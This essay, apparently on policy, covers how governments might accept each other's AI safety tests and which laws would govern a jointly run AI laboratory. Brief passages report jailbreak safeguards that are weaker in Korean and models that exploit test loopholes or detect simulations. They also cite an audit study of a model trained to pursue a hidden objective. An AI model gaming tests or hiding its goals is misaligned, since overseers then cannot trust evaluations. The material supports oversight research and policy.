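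*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The UAE is the only country in the hypothetical project that isn't a member. China isn't a member either.

| Joint test | Models | Languages | Who ran it |
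|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | United States, UK, Singapore |
| June 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | 9 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| July 2025, hacking | Two unnamed open models | Not compared | UK, EU, Australia |

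In the first exercise, three teams gave one model the same school maths problems. Singapore scored it at 89.9% and the United States at 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams compared code and found that their programs read the answers differently and set different limits on their length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

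The teams' scores differed more on a reading test, although no team had made a mistake. The UK scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The American team had let the model reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions.

If this had been a test of a dangerous ability, and the law banned any model that scored above 80, the model would have been allowed in the UK and Singapore but banned in the United States. In a test for dangerous abilities, an assessor who makes little effort gets a reassuring result. A developer that could choose its assessor would therefore have a reason to choose one that doesn't try very hard.

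The June 2025 exercise covered harms such as privacy violations and violent crime. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. A third AI model judged the answers, and the people who checked its judgments disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common disagreement, the AI judge had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help.

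National law also affected the results. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. In such cases, a country could accept the answers another country collected, but it would have to grade them itself.

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language, some of which asked the agent to commit fraud. Of the two models tested, one behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. With only 156 tasks, chance can move a result of 46% by about eight points either way, so some differences between languages may not be real. AI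 judges' ratings differed from people's in 15% to 41% of cases and were usually more lenient.

The hacking tests also had faults. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A government that saw only the score would have underestimated the model's capability.

The institutes designed these exercises to improve their methods, not to decide whether any model was safe. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers test settings, scoring, record-keeping and how to bring out a model's full ability. Another joint test would show whether the guidance narrows the gaps.

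Many governments can't yet assess AI safety well themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) examined how ready 24 countries were to manage the risks of advanced AI. Most had reasonably good institutions but were weaker at testing models and verifying compliance. These countries would benefit most from accepting foreign assessments, but they are also the least able to check them.

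### Britain's tests of two OpenAI models

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

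GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 of its runs and typically took about 15 hours and $168 of computing (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute tested a pre-release version of the model and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended.

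Governments may use these results but don't have to. They can accept a finding of danger more readily than a finding of safety. South Korea, for example, could reasonably rely on the finding that the models are very good at hacking. Careless testing can't give a model the ability to break into a well-protected network, although the setup error may have made the task easier. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence, since a more skilful tester might have got it to perform better.

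The British results don't show whether the safeguards would stop a criminal who writes in Korean. In the June 2025 exercise, at least one model's safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules) were particularly weak in Korean. South Korea would have to test the version on sale there, with its safeguards on.

The security company Irregular tested the same model on its own hacking challenges and got different results. It reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. Both assessors can be right, because they set different tasks, but a regulator that read only one report might greatly overestimate or underestimate the model's abilities.

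Two governments can avoid this problem by testing together. The American and British institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model in 2024 (Hersey, 2024, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*). Each government's own experts then know how the test worked, but a country with no experts can't take part.

### Whether assessments are reliable enough

In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims the company didn't intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But it called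 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A government that accepted only another country's conclusion that a model is "low risk" would not know the reason for it, and more capable models could make that reason false within months. Any acceptance should therefore apply to a named version of the model and expire when the developer releases a more capable one.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign regulator who saw only the public version could overestimate the monitoring. Governments that want to rely on each other's assessments therefore need a secure way to share confidential evidence. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they work, but withhold details that could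 help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system.

A model's behaviour in tests may mislead even honest assessors. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests. In the July 2025 exercise, some agents seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity as instructed and added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

Assessments are also hard to compare because developers argue for safety in different ways. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that two organisations can mean different things by a "robustness claim". They offer reusable templates that sort claims, arguments and evidence into standard types, and they propose a registry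 where agencies could share the safety cases they have verified.

The templates would help a Korean official find the weak step in an argument written for California, but they can't make the argument valid in both places. A developer might argue, for example, that its model helps hackers no more than models already on sale. That could be true in the United States and false in a country where nobody sells those models. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a system that evaluates bids for government contracts, which is a much easier case than an advanced general-purpose model.

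### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify countries whose AI rules and enforcement meet a shared minimum standard. Each country would continue to regulate its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling those countries the chips needed to train AI.

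Certification would make it harder for developers to escape safety rules by training abroad. If the UAE failed certification, the EU could refuse a model trained there, even though the hypothetical company that made it is American. The UAE would then have a reason to regulate training, since developers would otherwise go elsewhere.

There is a precedent in finance. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks tend to look more closely at business with them. The task force put the UAE on the list in March 2022 and took it off in February 2024, after the country strengthened enforcement. This suggests that grading countries can change what they do, at least when they depend on foreign business.

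Doing the same for AI would be harder. Customs officers can't tell by looking at a car part whether an uncertified AI helped design it. The most capable models come from the United States and China, so if either country failed to meet the standard, other countries would have to give up some of the best AI or ignore their own rule. Both countries would also have to help agree on the standard.

By December 2026 no government had set up such an organisation. The network's guidance may help develop a common standard for testing, but it is voluntary and carries no trade penalties. American export licences for chips restrict trade by country, but they don't depend on whether the buyer's country has good AI safety rules.

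### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long accepted much of each other's work. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and regulators elsewhere, including the EU's, relied largely on that decision when they approved the aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had not made clear to key FAA officials how powerful the software had become, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Regulators in other countries that relied on the FAA's assessment also missed the danger.

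After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, other regulators stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020. The EU did its own review and waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023.

The case shows that a trusted regulator can make a serious error that the others repeat. It doesn't show that recognition is always a mistake, since flying became very safe while regulators were relying on each other. But AI regulators have less experience than the FAA had and depend even more on what developers tell them.

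Withdrawing recognition also works better for aircraft than for AI models, because a country can ground a plane but can't recall a model once people have downloaded the weights. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a country should do its own checks before release.

After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA invited nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China and the UAE, to review how it had certified the aircraft. AI has no comparable arrangement that includes both countries.

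### The weakest accepted assessor

As with ethics reviews, a developer could choose the least demanding assessor that the countries accept. Even an honest assessor may miss a dangerous ability if it has little time or skill, so the developer may not need to find a dishonest one.

One safeguard is to share refusals and unfavourable results, since a developer could otherwise commission four assessments and publish only the best. Members of an agreement could require assessors to register each assessment before it starts and to report the result even if the developer ends the work early. After their first joint test, the institutes discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

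Spot checks of AI assessments would need a different design from those of drug trials. A drug regulator can recheck a sample drawn from hundreds of trials, but an AI assessor may see only a few advanced models a year, and missing the danger in one could be disastrous. Repeating a few tests on every model would be better. Suppose an assessor ran 200 tests and did 20 of them badly. If a second country repeated 20 tests chosen at random, it would have about an 89% chance of picking at least one bad one. The second country would also need the original settings and logs, or it couldn't tell a bad test from an ordinary difference in method.

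Repeating tests won't reveal a danger that none of them was designed to detect. Countries could check whether assessors would find such a danger by giving them a model with a deliberately hidden fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not. The study tested only one model, but it suggests that an agreement should specify how much access an assessor must have before other countries accept its findings.

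Each country also needs the right to suspend an assessor immediately without leaving the agreement. If a British laboratory passed a model that then helped someone attack a Korean hospital, South Korea should be able to stop accepting that laboratory's results the same day. It should tell the other members why, so that they can recheck any models they accepted based on the laboratory's assessments.

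## Whose law applies inside a jointly run international laboratory?

States that own a laboratory together can choose in its founding agreement whose safety law applies, but a private company must obey whatever laws apply to it. Among large scientific projects, CERN writes its own safety rules, ITER follows French law, and each partner in the International Space Station keeps jurisdiction over its own modules and people. Joint AI projects have so far been much smaller and have relied on ordinary national law.

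### CERN writes its own rules

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, straddles the border between Switzerland and France. Its accelerators produce radiation, and for decades different rules applied on each side of the border. CERN found this increasingly impractical because the site is a single technical unit.

CERN, France and Switzerland signed a joint agreement in November 2010, and it took effect the following September. Under this agreement, the *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010), CERN writes one set of rules for the whole site. The French and Swiss regulators then certify in writing that those rules protect people as well as national rules would, which applies the principle of equivalence to a laboratory instead of a country. The regulators must also consider CERN's operating needs.

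Inspectors from the two countries may visit together, but they agree the dates and topics with CERN in advance. They can add visits if necessary. CERN must answer their findings and report any significant incident immediately.

The hosts have less power to stop the work. According to the English draft in CERN (2010), their options "may include requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities". If CERN refused and the disagreement was about what the agreement means, the dispute would go to the president of CERN's Council and eventually to a single arbitrator. The hosts have some practical leverage, since CERN needs their permits to import radioactive materials and depends on them to take its radioactive waste.

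CERN has this freedom so that no single member state can control it (Forkel Wirth, 2016). National law still covers some matters on the site. For example, French or Swiss employment law applies to contractors' staff, depending on where most of the work under the contract is likely to take place (Assemblée nationale).

### ITER follows French law

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community. Article 14 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) requires the project to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, health, licensing and the environment. The organisation's immunities do not reduce this duty. Any decision on these matters needs Euratom's agreement, so the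 other members can't outvote the host side.

The difference from CERN is partly due to the hazard. ITER is a "basic nuclear installation", the French legal category for nuclear reactors and similar sites, but CERN is not, as Roy (2007) notes in *Licensing procedure for LHC*.

France is not itself a party to the ITER treaty, so it made a separate agreement with the organisation, published in the *Journal officiel de la République française* as *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008). French officials normally need the director general's consent to enter the site, but the agreement treats that consent as given for an agreed programme of inspections, including unannounced ones. The programme initially called for five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year. Officials can also enter during a fire or after they find a fault. If ITER breaks French safety law and the two sides can't settle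 the matter in time, France can order it to suspend operations in an emergency, and can do so without waiting if the danger is serious and imminent.

France's nuclear safety regulator, then called ASN, held up the ITER project in 2022 by enforcing an approval requirement it had set in 2013. ITER needed ASN's approval before assembling the reactor inside its cryostat, the steel chamber that encloses it. Without that approval, ITER could not weld the first two sections of the reactor vessel together, a step that World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* describes as irreversible.

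ITER applied in February 2021 to begin assembling the tokamak equipment inside the cryostat, and ASN refused on 25 January 2022. ASN's *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022) gives seven reasons. For instance, ITER had not shown that workers would be safe from radiation, and its shielding design was unfinished, so the weight the building would have to carry was uncertain. The first two vessel sections also had the wrong dimensions. ASN recommended a thorough design review with help from outside experts.

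The objection about dimensions, at least, concerned a real fault. Barabaschi (2025) reports in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* that ITER has been rebuilding the edges of the sections and had fully repaired four of the nine by mid-2025. ITER also had to replace corroded cooling pipes, so the regulator's refusal doesn't explain the whole delay. By the end of 2025 three sections were in position, but ITER still lacked permission to assemble the vessel and planned to apply in 2026, according to ASNR, ASN's successor.

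French law also classed ITER's vacuum vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category designed for fission reactors, in which pressure is the main load. The category suited ITER poorly because electromagnetic forces matter far more than pressure there. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) reports that ASNR exempted the vessel from the pressure equipment rules in April 2026 at ITER's request, but continues to oversee it.

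### The Space Station divides jurisdiction

The partners in the International Space Station are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries that acts as one partner. Under the 1998 treaty, reproduced in the US Department of State's *Space Station* (1998), each partner registers the modules it supplies and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals on board. If a Japanese astronaut damages equipment in an American module, both countries have jurisdiction.

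On the International Space Station, the United States sets the overall safety requirements, and each partner writes detailed ones for its own modules. The partners' space agencies manage the station through joint bodies that aim for consensus. Separate memoranda between the agencies specify what happens when they can't agree.

The partners have also promised not to sue each other, or each other's contractors, for most damage. This "cross-waiver" doesn't cover wilful misconduct, and an injured astronaut or a dead astronaut's family can still bring claims. The partners remain liable to outsiders under the 1972 Liability Convention, which makes a launching state pay for harm on the ground even if it was not at fault.

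The convention doesn't cover harm to a launching state's own citizens. So when a piece of metal from a pallet of old batteries discarded from the station fell through the roof of a house in Florida in March 2024, the family claimed about $80,000 from NASA under American law.

| | CERN | ITER | Space Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose safety rules apply | CERN's, once both hosts have certified them | France's | American rules overall, and each partner's for its own modules |
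| Who can inspect | French and Swiss regulators, mostly on agreed dates | The French regulator, including without notice | The partners' agencies, through joint bodies |
| Who can stop work | CERN, possibly at a host's request | France | Each partner in its own modules, with the memoranda governing disputes |
| Who pays outsiders for harm | CERN, but the 2010 agreement has no compensation rules | The ITER Organization, not its members | The partner states |

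### Immunity from national courts

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so that no country can control them through its own judges. This can leave victims with no court to hear their claims. ITER's agreement with France makes an exception for someone hit by one of the organisation's vehicles, who can sue it in France, but not for someone harmed by radiation.

The ITER treaty requires the organisation to compensate people for damage for which it is legally liable. But this requirement doesn't waive its immunity, and any one of the seven members can block a waiver, so a victim could have a right to compensation but no court to enforce it. If claims exceeded ITER's budget and insurance, the members would have to agree unanimously to pay more.

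An international organization's immunity can block lawsuits even when the harm is large. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and about 10,000 people died. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the United Nations was immune.

Courts have set some limits on the immunity of international organisations. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity from an employment claim, partly because the workers had another way to pursue it. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that American law by default gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, and people can sue foreign governments over commercial activity. The Indian villagers who brought the case later lost because lower courts found that it was essentially about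 conduct in India. An AI laboratory that sold its model in the United States might therefore face claims there over the sale, but probably not over training in the UAE. However, its founding treaty could give it wider immunity than the default.

### How BigScience trained BLOOM

BigScience, the best-known joint AI project, had no treaty and no legal immunity. It brought together about 1,000 researchers from dozens of countries to build BLOOM, an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters. They trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The AI company Hugging Face started the project with French public research bodies, but the partners never formed a legal entity.

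The training text covered 46 human languages, so it came from places with very different laws on privacy and copyright. In *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022), Yacine Jernite and colleagues proposed that hosts in different regions store the data. Each host would follow local law and agree terms with the rights holders. The plan resembles federated analysis, but the project copied the text to France for training. It removed some personal details, such as email addresses, from web text. Afterwards it restricted access to parts of the collection according to their sources' terms.

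No founding document placed all of BigScience under one country's law. French and EU law applied to the copying and training in France because the work took place there. BLOOM's licence prohibits uses that break any applicable law, but does not specify which country's law governs disputes. Leaving this unsettled did little harm, because BLOOM was not especially dangerous. Training took about 4×10^23 operations, roughly 4% of the EU's later threshold for systemic risk.

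### OpenEuroLLM's legal form

OpenEuroLLM, a European project that began in February 2025, is more formal. Twenty universities, companies and computing centres are building open language models with a budget of about €37 million, more than half of it from the EU. Charles University in Prague coordinates the work. The partners work under a grant agreement with the EU and a contract among themselves, and haven't created a new organisation. EU law governs the grant agreement, and Belgian law fills any gaps.

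That choice of law applies to disputes about the grant, not to safety. The project uses public supercomputers in countries including Finland, Italy and Spain, and each computing centre is subject to local law. The AI Act covers the models throughout the EU. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, so the Act's duties would probably fall on Charles University, the coordinator, even though others run the machines. The arrangement works because all these countries share one AI law, which a worldwide laboratory wouldn't have.

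### Proposals for a joint frontier laboratory

People who call for a "CERN for AI" often mean shared funding and large computers, not CERN's legal status. In February 2025 the European Commission described its planned AI gigafactories, very large data centres with public and private funding, as "akin to a CERN for AI". But the Commission did not propose letting the gigafactories write their own safety rules.

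Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies train the most advanced models together. Belfield also proposes national rules that could eventually require a regulator's approval before a large training run and again before release. Auditors would check data centres, and a new international agency would monitor the national systems. These rules would give the host country substantial law to apply to a joint laboratory. But the host might also be a part-owner of the laboratory, which would give its regulator a reason to be lenient.

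In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose an international laboratory that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. They do not specify what legislation would enforce the ban on everyone else. The ban would determine who may train a model, but not which inspectors may enter the laboratory or who pays if the model escapes. Those two questions would matter more than they do today, because no competitor could offer a safer alternative.

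### Testing the three arrangements on AI

Suppose the United States, the UK, the EU and South Korea took over the invented project and ran it as a joint laboratory, still training the model in the UAE. Under ITER's rule, the laboratory would have to follow the UAE's safety law, which imposes no duties on AI training. The rule protects people only if the host country has a good safety law. The members could choose another host, place the site under another country's law as a data embassy does, or write minimum safety duties into the treaty.

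CERN's arrangement has a similar weakness. Regulators compare CERN's rules with national law and can also draw on detailed international standards for radiation. Regulators in the UAE and the UK would have no national rules on AI training to use for comparison, and international AI standards are much less developed. Certification could still work if the members first agreed on a standard. It would suit a fast-changing technology because the laboratory could rewrite its rules without waiting for a legislature.

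The Space Station's division of jurisdiction by module doesn't suit an AI model. Every chip contributes to the same set of weights, so no country could regulate only its own part. If the members spread the training over three countries, each site would have a copy, and halting one wouldn't stop the other two. Jurisdiction by nationality would still be useful for individuals. For example, an American engineer who stole the weights would remain subject to American law.

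The members could also copy the cross-waiver, so that a British team could report a mistake that damaged American equipment without fear of a lawsuit. But they should keep outsiders' right to claim compensation, and back it with insurance and an independent tribunal.

Existing AI laws would leave gaps even without immunity. A laboratory that used its model only for science could rely on the EU's research exclusion more easily than a company that plans to sell its model. A government-funded laboratory could also argue that it had no revenue, whatever its budget, and was therefore exempt from California's duties for large developers. The founding treaty may therefore be the only way to impose safety duties that apply during training. It should include a clause like ITER's, so that the laboratory can't use immunity to avoid those duties.

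### Who should be able to halt the training

A host country's power to stop the work can protect everyone, as it did when ASN, the French nuclear regulator, refused to let ITER weld misshapen parts. The host can also use this power to bargain once the other members have spent billions on the site. If the UAE were the host, for example, it could refuse to let training resume until it received a copy of the weights. A host that earns money from the laboratory might never use the power at all.

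The treaty could limit both problems by letting any member halt training for two weeks but requiring a majority to extend the halt. If five members, including the host, made mistakes as often as the five national reviewers in the earlier example, a safe training run would have a 41% chance of a two-week halt but less than a 1% chance of a longer one. At least one member would almost certainly halt a dangerous run, and the majority would rarely let it resume.

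Members that halt the training should have to give written reasons, as ASN did, and the laboratory should have to answer them before the vote. ASN had a year to examine ITER's application, which would be far too long for a training run that lasts a few months. The halt would also have to cover every saved copy of the model, wherever it is stored.
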